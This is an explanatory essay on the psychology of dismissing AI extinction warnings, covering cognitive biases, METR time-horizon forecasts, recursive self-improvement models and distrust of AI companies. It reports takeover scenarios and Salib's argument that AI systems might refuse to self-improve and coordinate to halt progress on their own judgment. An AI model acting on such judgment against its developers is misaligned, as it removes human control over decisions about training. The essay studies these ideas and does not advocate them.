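Normalcy bias is disaster researchers' term for the tendency to underestimate how badly a disaster could disrupt ordinary life. When people notice a sign of danger that does not fit their routine, they look for an ordinary explanation and carry on, or wait for somebody else to react. Much of the evidence comes from interviews with disaster survivors, who may misremember what they thought at the time.

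Latané and Darley (1968), in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, asked students to fill in a questionnaire and then let smoke into the room through a vent. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Students who didn't report it later explained it as steam or vapour from the air conditioning. Since most students reacted when alone, the experiment suggests that other people's calm matters at least as much as any built-in assumption that all is well. Someone who hears that AI may kill everyone, and sees everyone else going to work as usual, is in a loosely similar position.

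The nearest evidence on AI comes from a study of worries about job loss. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang showed people forecasts that "transformative AI" would arrive at various dates between 2026 and 2060. Earlier dates made them only slightly more worried and did not significantly change their views on government safety nets. Normalcy bias would produce this result, but so would distrust of the forecasts. The assumption that tomorrow will be like today is usually correct, and it becomes a bias when people keep it despite good evidence that something has changed.

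### Insensitivity to the number of victims

People's concern often fails to grow in proportion to the number of lives at stake, a pattern called scope insensitivity. One explanation is that a person who hears a large number pictures a single victim or scene and responds to that. In *Measuring Natural Resource Damages with Contingent Valuation* (1993), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues asked separate groups how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answer was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Other surveys have found that people will pay more to prevent greater harm, but seldom in proportion.

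In Ward's study on AI, stories about one identifiable victim raised concern more than versions that gave statistics about the same problem, and readers' ratings of how vivid the stories were accounted for the difference. This is a problem for anyone warning of extinction, because it could kill billions of people but there are no victims yet to describe.

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) studied how 2,507 people in Britain and the United States judged human extinction. Participants thought humanity should prevent its own extinction, but most did not consider it uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that killed nearly everyone and left survivors who could rebuild. More of them did when asked to think about the long-term consequences, which suggests that they had focused on the immediate deaths. Scope insensitivity therefore seems a poor explanation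 for literal denial, but a better one for why people who believe the warning may treat extinction as one more large disaster.

### Believing that the world is just

Many people believe, to varying degrees, that the world is fair and people generally get what they deserve. A warning that innocent people will suffer conflicts with this belief, and one way to resolve the conflict is to decide that the warning is false.

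Feinberg and Willer (2011), in *Apocalypse Soon?*, tested this with messages about climate change. They measured the just-world beliefs of 97 students at Berkeley, then gave each student one of two news articles. Both articles began with the same facts, but one went on to describe devastating consequences and the other possible solutions. Students with strong just-world beliefs became more sceptical about global warming after reading the dire article, but not after the hopeful one. In a second experiment, 45 volunteers unscrambled sentences, and some of them were given sentences about justice prevailing. All of them then watched videos that showed global warming as a threat to children. Those who had unscrambled the sentences about justice were afterwards more sceptical and less willing to reduce their own carbon emissions.

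These were small experiments, and the second relied on priming, a technique whose results other researchers have often failed to repeat. They also predict a backlash only among people with strong just-world beliefs. Johanna's average results cannot rule that out for AI, because they do not show how this group reacted. But that study, like the climate experiments, compared an article that dwelt on the danger with one that dwelt on possible remedies, and the frightening article raised perceived risk more. Readers of the hopeful article found it more credible and considered regulation more likely to work. So the climate finding is a reason to offer remedies along with a warning, but not yet a reason to expect dire warnings about AI to backfire.

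### Science fiction

Most people have seen a fictional AI catastrophe in a film. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) cites a 2016 survey in which only 19% of respondents had seen none of several films about AI, such as *The Terminator*. In a study quoted in *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science Fiction in HCI Literature* (2018), most participants responded to the term "AI" by describing science fiction films. They named Skynet, the AI that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* series, and HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

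These films give people a picture of a danger they have never experienced, but the picture is often wrong. In *The Terminator*, Skynet hates humanity and sends robots to gun people down. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) points out that serious arguments about superintelligence emphasise AI that is indifferent to people, not hostile. Such a system could do enormous harm in pursuit of some other goal, and it would not need a body. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were software, and so is the swarm that Amodei fears could take over the internet. People who picture *The Terminator* may reject the warning because they rightly doubt that killer robots are coming, even though the warning does not depend on killer robots.

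The resemblance to science fiction also makes these warnings easy to dismiss. The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* describes takeover scenarios as "based less on science than science fiction". That complaint may be fair for a particular scenario if the critic can say which step would not happen, but a film with a similar plot is not evidence for or against the scenario.

It is less clear how many people dismiss warnings for this reason. The evidence is mostly commentary and interviews, such as *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, in which experts complained that Hollywood distracts the public from what AI can currently do. In a British survey cited in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, most of eight common stories about AI caused more concern than excitement, so fiction may frighten more people than it reassures. Describing AI as if it were a person seems to matter little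 by itself. In the main part of their experiment, Hou and colleagues gave 718 people neutral articles that described AI in either humanlike or plainer terms, and the wording made little or no difference to most of their views.

### Personality and fear of AI

Some people are more inclined than others to worry about AI, whatever the message. In June 2023, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano surveyed 402 US residents, after having a randomly chosen group of them talk to a chatbot for at least ten minutes. *P(doom) versus AI optimism* reports that most participants disagreed with extreme negative views of AI. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*, most people rejected statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world".

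People who were lonelier or more neurotic (prone to anxiety and other negative emotions) tended to view AI's large-scale impact less favourably. People who were agreeable, familiar with technology, or in better social health (sociability, social competence and self-esteem) tended to view it more favourably. These are correlations, so they do not show that loneliness makes people fear AI. The survey is more than three years old, and it measured worry, not estimates of probability.

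Findings on other traits are less consistent. *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?* reports that extraverted women were less likely to see ChatGPT as a danger to humanity, whereas earlier research found that introverts were more positive about AI. *On pessimism aversion in the context of artificial intelligence* tested a measure of the tendency to neglect AI's dangers on 543 people and found that it overlapped strongly with simple questions about whether they viewed AI positively or negatively. Someone who scores high may be ignoring the dangers or may just like AI.

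### When fear exaggerates a danger

Fear and vividness can also make people overrate a danger. People judge how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, which is called the availability heuristic. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that reports of a suicide linked to a chatbot can make such deaths seem more common than they are. They still recommend vivid stories of present harm, "regardless of how common they may be", to get AI onto the political agenda. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* is more cautious, and warns that the television series *Chernobyl* may have made people too afraid of nuclear power.

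Pessimism about society may have a similar effect. The psychologist Tali Sharot has found that people tend to be optimistic about their own lives and pessimistic about society. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* uses this gap, together with motivated reasoning, to explain why intelligent people believe that AI threatens humanity's survival. The gap could equally explain why someone who expects AI to harm society makes no preparations, since they expect to be fine themselves.

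Strong emotion can also make people neglect probability. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, asked people what they would pay to avoid either an electric shock or the loss of $20. The typical person would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing the money and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. For the shock, the figures were $7 and $10. If the prospect of extinction affects people as the shock did, someone frightened of it may react almost as strongly to a p(doom) of 1% as to one of 99%.

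Acting on an exaggerated fear can be dangerous. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, although driving is far more dangerous. Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, estimated that about 1,500 more people died on the roads over the following year as a result.

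## Why accelerating progress is hard to judge

People can picture an AI catastrophe and still reject the warnings of 2026 because the dates seem too close to be believable. Amodei's fear that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within six to 12 months depends on AI improving very quickly. When each improvement speeds up the next, progress compounds, and most people underestimate how fast compounding quantities grow, a tendency psychologists call exponential growth bias. The evidence for this bias is strong in simple numerical tasks, but it is less clear how much it distorts judgements about AI.

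### Experiments on exponential growth

In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people a pollution index for five successive years (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and asked what it would be five years later. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, and at that rate the index would reach about 22,000. Nine in ten participants gave less than half of that. In some versions of the task, two thirds gave less than a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth did not improve their answers.

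The participants expected growth, but at far too low a rate. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) describes a formula that fits the earlier answers. By that formula, a typical person would continue a series that doubles at every step as if it grew by roughly 15% or less. As the title says, showing people more of the series did not help. So another year of data on AI may not make the pattern obvious to someone who cannot see it now.

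People judge exponential growth more accurately when the numbers are presented differently. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), Timmers and Wagenaar found that errors were considerably smaller when people saw decreasing series. A rising population density, for example, can also be shown as a shrinking area of land per person. In *Intuition and exponential growth* (2021), Schonger and Sele gave one group a growth rate and another group the doubling time of the same process. The bias was much smaller with doubling times, but participants still vastly underestimated how much difference it makes to slow a fast-growing process. Someone who makes this mistake about AI may underestimate both the danger of rapid progress and the benefit of slowing it.

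The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers test the bias on a danger people were living through. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies of Americans from the second half of March 2020, when US cases were doubling about every three days. In the first, people guessed the number of cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they underestimated the growth by 46%. Conservatives made larger errors than liberals.

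In the second study, some participants first read a three-sentence reminder that cases kept doubling every three days and that many people forget this. Their estimates were less biased than those of people who read nothing. In the third, everyone learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then predicted the number 15 days later. Those who first wrote down a guess for each three-day step gave final estimates nearly three times as high as the others did. In both studies, the people who received this help, whether the reminder or the step-by-step guesses, also supported social distancing more. If the help had made no difference to their support, gaps that large would arise by chance about one time in 50.

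These results conflict with the 1975 finding that instruction does not help. Lammers and colleagues suggest that people were more willing to learn because the virus threatened them and filled the news. The help was also very specific. Participants in the third study knew that cases doubled every three days and were asked about three-day steps, so they only had to double a number five times.

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the same bias leads people to dismiss warnings about self-improving AI, because someone with no feel for exponential growth will find a scenario of runaway progress unrealistic. They cite Schonger and Sele as evidence that even highly educated people who know about the bias still have it. But they did not test whether it affects beliefs about AI. Wagenaar and Sagaria knew the right answer in their experiments because they chose the rule that their series followed,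 whereas nobody knows what rule AI progress will follow. Someone who makes a low forecast may be miscalculating exponential growth, or may understand it and expect progress to slow down.

### An example with AI

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

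Suppose, as an illustration, that this continued for exactly a year. The time horizon would double about 3.3 times (12 ÷ 3.6) and reach about 272 hours (27 × 2^3.33). Someone who assumed linear growth, with every 3.6 months adding the same 27 hours as the first, would expect about 117 hours. Someone who instead projected forward the 13.5 hours gained in the 3.6 months before the year began would expect only 72.

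The economists Levy and Tasoff built a model that covers the cases in between. It has a parameter, α, which runs from 0 for someone who treats growth as a straight line to 1 for someone who judges it correctly. If a quantity grows by a fraction i in each of n periods, the person expects it to multiply by

(1 + αi)^n + (1 − α)in

In the METR example, i is 1 because the quantity doubles in each period, and n is 3.33. An α of 0 gives the straight-line forecast of 117 hours, and an α of 1 gives the exponential forecast of 272. Someone with an α of 0.5 expects about 149 hours, which is much closer to the straight-line forecast. Levy and Tasoff studied saving and borrowing. In their model, a biased borrower underestimates how fast a debt will grow, and so has to keep cutting back on spending plans. Similarly, a biased forecaster of AI should have to keep raising their forecasts.

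But two people who both compound correctly can still make very different forecasts if they assume different doubling times. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time at about 131 days since 2023 and about 196 days over its whole record. At the 196-day rate, a time horizon of 27 hours would grow to about 98 hours in a year. Someone who correctly compounds the long-run trend would therefore give a lower forecast than someone who extends the recent trend in a straight line.

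The starting figure is also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the estimates of how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The 27-hour figure could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. As long as the trend continues, an error of that size would shift the date at which AI reaches any given level by only about four months. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

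### What self-improvement adds

Growth at a constant rate is only one of the ways in which AI could develop. A simple equation describes several:

dI/dt = k·I^p

Here I is AI capability, dI/dt is how fast it is improving, and k is a positive constant. The exponent p is how strongly capability feeds back into the speed of progress. If p is 0, there is no feedback and capability grows in a straight line.

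If p is between 0 and 1, better AI speeds up research, but the difficulty of finding further improvements grows faster, so each doubling takes longer than the last. If p is exactly 1, the two effects balance and the doubling time stays the same. If p is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last, and the equation reaches infinity at a definite date. No real system can reach infinity, so something outside the equation would have to stop the growth first, perhaps at a level far beyond human ability.

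In general, each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. The table applies this to the METR example, with a first doubling of 3.6 months in every row. The values of p are illustrations, not estimates.

| p | Each doubling compared with the last | Time horizon after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Takes twice as long | 117 hours |
| 0.5 | Takes about 1.4 times as long | 153 hours |
| 1 | Takes the same time | 272 hours |
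| 1.2 | Takes about 13% less time | 455 hours |
| 2 | Takes half as long | Infinite after 7.2 months |

AI helps to build better AI in every row except the first. Someone who shows that AI is improving itself has therefore ruled out only the first row, and still needs to show that improvements are not getting harder to find too quickly. Good's 1965 argument has this gap. He explained why an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, but not how much better. If the first redesign made a machine 10% more capable, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, the machines could keep improving forever without becoming more than about 21% more capable than the original.

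The value of p also depends on how people measure capability. If task length has a constant doubling time, p is 1 when capability is measured by task length, but 0 when it is measured by the number of doublings, which rises in a straight line. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, behaves roughly like the second measure. Naam (2026) notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that about five points on the index have corresponded to one doubling of METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate. Two people can therefore correctly describe the same progress as steady, judging by the index, or explosive, judging by task length.

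The most direct evidence of feedback comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which four researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess is that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI doing research. thezvi adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

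If progress on a capability index doubles in speed, the doubling time of task length roughly halves, as expected if p were above 1 for task length. But a single change of pace could also be a one-off gain, equivalent to a larger k, with growth then continuing at a faster but constant rate. Telling the two apart would take several more years of shortening doubling times, or perhaps several more months at this speed.

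Outsiders cannot examine the assessment closely, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic's complaint that the report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence, though Cotra also thinks that some existing evidence, taken at face value, implies extreme superintelligence within a year.

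### Forecasts that were too low

If exponential growth bias distorts people's expectations of AI, their forecasts should usually be too low, and lately they have been. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. The general public underestimated AI the most, along with superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting geopolitical events. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had $100 billion by July.

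AI experts' forecasts were more accurate but still underestimated the speed of progress. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a major unsolved problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution that its AI agents had found to one of the Millennium Prize problems. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as advances they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI rapidly automates its own development, seemed extreme to many readers, but events have moved at 70% to 90% of the speed it described.

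Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, also underestimated how fast AI would improve. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

Todd gives two main reasons for these misses. The first is that Todd had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can represent as much progress as a later rise from 10% to 20%, and so expected the later score to be nearer to 12%. This mistake is very close to exponential growth bias, even though Todd follows AI for a living. The second is that progress had sped up in 2024 and it was unclear whether that would last, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. This was a reasonable way to handle the uncertainty, but it turned out to be wrong.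 We can't tell from the forecasts alone which of these mistakes other people made.

Todd's comparison covers mostly test scores and revenue, and forecasters got some other things right. Most expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd agrees there hasn't been one. A person who judges AI by changes in their own town may have noticed very little, and may have forecast the following 18 months of their own life quite accurately.

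### Forecasts that were too high

People who know that they have underestimated AI can also overcorrect. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. A few weeks later Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Cotra, 2026) raised the forecast to more than 100 hours. METR's figure in November was 27 hours. METR had changed its tasks, so the comparison is rough, but the first forecast now looks much more accurate than the revised one.

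Predictions of a slowdown have also failed. Early in 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year* calculated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicted that slower growth would return in 2026 or 2027 because companies could not keep rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, once it made up a large share of their computing budgets. Growth was still tenfold a year in November, though the argument may still prove right about 2027.

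A more serious objection is that METR's tests do not resemble real work. Naam compared them with data on how employees at OpenAI and Google use AI. At a success rate of 80%, AI could complete tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for badly specified tasks. Estimates derived from capability scores were 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. The gap arises partly because METR's tasks have clear right answers, and partly because METR times its tasks on generally skilled people, who work much more slowly than specialists.

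If real-world ability were growing as fast as METR's time horizon, a 33-fold gap between the two would mean a delay of only about 18 months. Naam argues that real-world ability is growing more slowly, so the gap keeps widening. But progress inside the companies is still rapid. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. Naam's figures give good reason to doubt that AI can already do days of research alone, but they are weak evidence that it will remain unable to.

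### What could slow the loop

Schonger and Sele point out that most growing quantities have some limit, so a logistic curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens, may describe them better in the long run. A virus, for example, eventually runs out of people to infect. The early part of the curve gives very little information about where the limit is, so although AI progress must surely level off, it could do so well above human ability.

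AI research also needs time and expensive chips, because testing an idea usually means training a model. A million extra AI researchers would have to share the same chips. If AI did four fifths of the work instantly and the remaining fifth took as long as before, research would be only five times faster. OpenAI's agents are already much better at some parts of this work than others. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

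Faster progress may also have causes other than feedback. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the recent acceleration. If so, progress could slow when the money runs short. METR considered this explanation for Anthropic and, by Rodriguez's account, ruled out greater computing power as the cause. Outsiders cannot easily settle the disagreement while so much of METR's evidence remains secret. The acceleration may also be narrower than it looks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear speed-up since 2024 but warned that it may not extend far beyond programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check a model's answers and use the results to train it.

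AI systems might also choose not to improve themselves. The law professor Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that a more capable AI would threaten its predecessor for the same reasons it would threaten people. If an AI whose goal is to make paper clips built a stronger AI to collect steel, the new system might dismantle its maker's hardware for the metal. Giving the new system the original goal might not help, because the two would be rivals if each got credit only for the paper clips it made itself.

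An AI with this problem would want to hold off until it knew how to align its successor. Whether it did so would depend on the order in which it acquired three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger, and solving alignment. Salib thinks an AI of roughly human ability would recognise the danger, as people do, but would find alignment as hard as people do. Such systems might also be better than people at agreeing to stop. Salib therefore predicts that progress will pause at around the human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

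At present, people at AI companies, not AI systems, decide whether to train the next model, and the agents that help with the work follow instructions. Salib accepts that people could build a dangerous superintelligence without any AI wanting them to. The argument would become relevant if AI systems started to make those decisions themselves, and by then p could already be above 1.

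## Distrust of the people who give the warning

Few people can check a forecast about self-improving AI for themselves, so they judge it partly by who is making it. A sensible homeowner gives less weight to a warning about a leaky roof from a roofer who knocks on the door than from a neighbour, because the roofer has a reason to give it even when the roof is fine. Most of the warnings of 2026 came from people who build and sell AI, and few Americans trust them. In September, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 45% of adults had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies and 29% had "not so much", while 21% had some and 3% had a lot.

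### Marketing and share prices

In a Halloween letter in The Batch, the AI researcher Andrew Ng described how frightening claims about AI can serve as marketing. They can attract investors, because a technology that could destroy the world sounds valuable. They also bring cheap publicity and let a company present its own product as the safe one. Ng thought that some people become alarmist without planning to. They say something mild about the dangers, enjoy the attention, go a little further, and then feel obliged to stay consistent. But he also wrote that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, and that arguments about substance should carry the most weight.

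By September 2026 the charge was easy to make against Anthropic, which was preparing an IPO, its first sale of shares to the public. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, noted that some readers took Amodei's essay on pacing for "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO", while others thought it did not go nearly far enough. Karpf believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to commercial ambition, since Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public". OpenAI did better by that test, since Altman said that safety concerns would delay its own IPO until at least 2027, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Yet Karpf trusts Altman less than Amodei, so even a sacrifice may not persuade someone who already doubts the person making it.

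Financial Express' *'Fear plays into China's hands'* (2026) reported that AI-related shares fell worldwide on the Monday after Amodei's essay, because a slower build-out would mean less demand for chips and data centres. The fall counts against the simple version of the charge, that talk of doom raises the price of AI stocks, but one day's trading cannot show what the warnings will do for Anthropic, which had no publicly traded shares.

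David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, suggested another selfish motive. He told the companies to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models scared them, but to stop pretending to be purely altruistic. He said they could face enormous product-liability claims if their products enabled a truly damaging cyberattack. This motive is plausible, but a company has it only if it thinks its products might enable such an attack, so the charge supports part of the warning.

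### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when regulated companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Ng accused companies that train large models of pushing governments to burden their competitors, including those that release their models openly. Karpf made a similar charge against Amodei, who wants the government to require the whole industry to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Anthropic would have to change little to comply with such a rule, but its rivals would have to change more.

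Karpf's most detailed objection is to Amodei's plan to place outside evaluators inside each company. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf replied that bank supervision works because the government requires it and can impose severe fines. He argued that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the employees beside them will eventually apply for jobs at the company, and that if they earn the same, the money comes from the investors whose interests they are supposed to check. He expected a relationship like the one between Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

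None of this is a reason to think AI is safe. Karpf wants the government to regulate AI companies more aggressively and hold them liable for the harm they cause. If he is right, the public should distrust Amodei's remedy but could still believe the warning.

Members of the Trump administration found the companies' behaviour suspicious for nearly the opposite reason. Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Vice President JD Vance felt a "bit weird" about companies begging the government to regulate them. The same rules cannot both ruin Anthropic and protect it from competition, though they could cost it money and cost its rivals more. Critics who accuse the companies of seeking regulatory capture need to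 say which rule would help which company.

### China's objections

Chinese officials and state media also accused Amodei of having a hidden motive. According to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026), the foreign ministry called his warning fearmongering. Global Times' *Targeting China’s AI* described the essay as a "Cold War playbook" that would hold China back through technological barriers and "regulatory monopolies". Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that China Daily accused Amodei, Altman and Musk of coordinating to blunt China's progress, win favourable policy at home and keep investors enthusiastic.

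Part of the charge is true. Amodei did propose banning sales of powerful chips to China and cracking down on distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. He wanted to widen the American lead before negotiating a slowdown with China. But the Chinese government has its own reasons to oppose such restrictions, and its media did not dispute the underlying danger. Global Times listed runaway technology among the challenges facing all of humanity, and Chinese standards officials say that AI needs monitoring because it may go beyond human control.

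A later Global Times article, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), quoted Chinese experts who thought that the Americans calling for a slowdown and those opposing one both aimed to contain China. If so, that aim cannot explain why only one group warned of catastrophe.

### The "doomer" label

Strictly speaking, a doomer is someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is inevitable, but critics use the word for almost anyone who warns of one. They imply that the person sincerely believes the warning but came to believe it the way people join a sect, whereas the charges of marketing and capture are accusations of lying.

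In his January 2026 essay, Amodei himself urged readers to avoid "doomerism", by which he meant both believing that doom is certain and thinking about AI risks in a "quasi-religious way". He complained about people who sounded like religion or science fiction and demanded extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi replied that this was an ad hominem attack and that any accurate description of a world with very powerful AI would sound like science fiction. Zvi then made an argument about motives too, blaming the backlash against such warnings mainly on a coordinated effort by powerful economic interests.

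Eight months later, Amodei was himself a target of such distrust. Basu (2026) reported in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Sacks had portrayed alarm about AI as the work of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. When the warnings spread in September, Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that these were a coordinated "psyop" (psychological operation) tied to the election season and to competition from open-source AI.

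The AI industry probably did not invent the idea that machines might escape human control, since Turing and Good described it decades before any of today's AI companies existed. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) traces the modern version to the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and notes that the philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking endorsed it before Silicon Valley's tycoons did. Companies can still exploit the idea. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that stories about superintelligence do "very intentional political work", drawing governments' energy towards speculative future systems.

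### Trump's position from September to December

Trump first responded to Amodei's essay the weekend it appeared. He told reporters in Ireland that the warnings were exaggerated and that "negative forces" were raising things that would not happen. He did not say who these forces were, and he conceded that "we can put guardrails".

On Monday 14 September, Trump went much further, writing in a series of social media posts that AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "is a HOAX". He also described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, which he said pleased only China, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The same day he phoned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference, and told the audience over the speaker that "the robots will not be taking over".

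Taken at face value, Trump's hoax post is literal denial. The reasons he gave concerned who was issuing the warning and who would gain from it, not what AI agents can do. He also suggested that the people who wanted guardrails had warned about climate change, which he calls a hoax too. Climate change is real, so the comparison does not show a history of false alarms, which would be a fair reason to discount a source. Most of his 2024 voters in that week's Politico poll nevertheless saw at least a moderate risk.

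Two weeks later Trump signed an agreement on AI safety with some of the people whose warnings he had dismissed. The signatories included Amodei, Altman and Musk, as well as Huang and the heads of Google and Meta, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The agreement is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that the companies promised to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and that they want an independent committee to start overseeing this work by 31 January 2027. IBTimes UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026) reports that on the day of the agreement Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows. In October he announced a Super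 Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with the stated purpose of keeping America in the lead.

Trump's language softened in November. According to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*, he told 60 Minutes that the risks were manageable and that he didn't "mind guardrails" as long as they did not put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* notes that Democrats had just won the midterm elections and that Trump said he was ready to work with them on safeguards. The election may explain his softer language better than any change in his view of the technology.

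On 19 November Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed very careful management. Reports differ on what he said next. Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) reports that he opposed any form of "globalist regulation", while IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, which drew on the White House press pool, gives the phrase as "robust regulation". The difference matters because a president who opposes only globalist regulation could still sign a strict American law.

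By November, Trump accepted that AI carried some danger. But he did not withdraw his claim that an AI takeover was a hoax, and "bad elements" could mean hacking or fraud.

### How much to discount a warning

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a belief in the light of new evidence, shows how much a warning from a suspect source should count. It requires three numbers: how likely the danger seemed beforehand, how likely the source would be to warn if the danger were real, and how likely the source would be to warn if it were not. The rule is

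P(danger | warning) = P(danger) × P(warning | danger) ÷ P(warning)

where P(warning) is the overall chance of hearing the warning, whether or not the danger is real.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that the danger is real, and that an AI company would warn of it 90% of the time if it were real and 60% of the time if it were not, because warnings are good publicity. In 1,000 such situations, the danger would be real in 50, and the company would warn in 45 of those. It would also warn in 570 of the other 950. Only 45 of the 615 warnings would be true, so hearing one should raise the person's estimate from 5% to about 7%.

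Now suppose an employee resigns and gives the same warning. Resigning is a major sacrifice, so the person thinks an employee would do this 50% of the time if the danger were real and only 5% of the time if it were not. The rule gives 25 true warnings out of 72.5, and belief rises to about 35%. The employee is less likely than the company to warn of a real danger, but the employee's warning is much stronger evidence because the employee would rarely give it if there were no danger.

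The table adds three other sources that a sceptic might have in mind.

| Who gives the warning | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance of warning if it is not | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that gains from publicity | 90% | 60% | About 7% |
| Company that warns as often either way | 90% | 90% | 5% |
| Company that tends to hide real dangers | 30% | 60% | About 3% |
| Employee who resigns | 50% | 5% | About 35% |
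| Employee who resigns, from an alarmist circle | 50% | 30% | About 8% |

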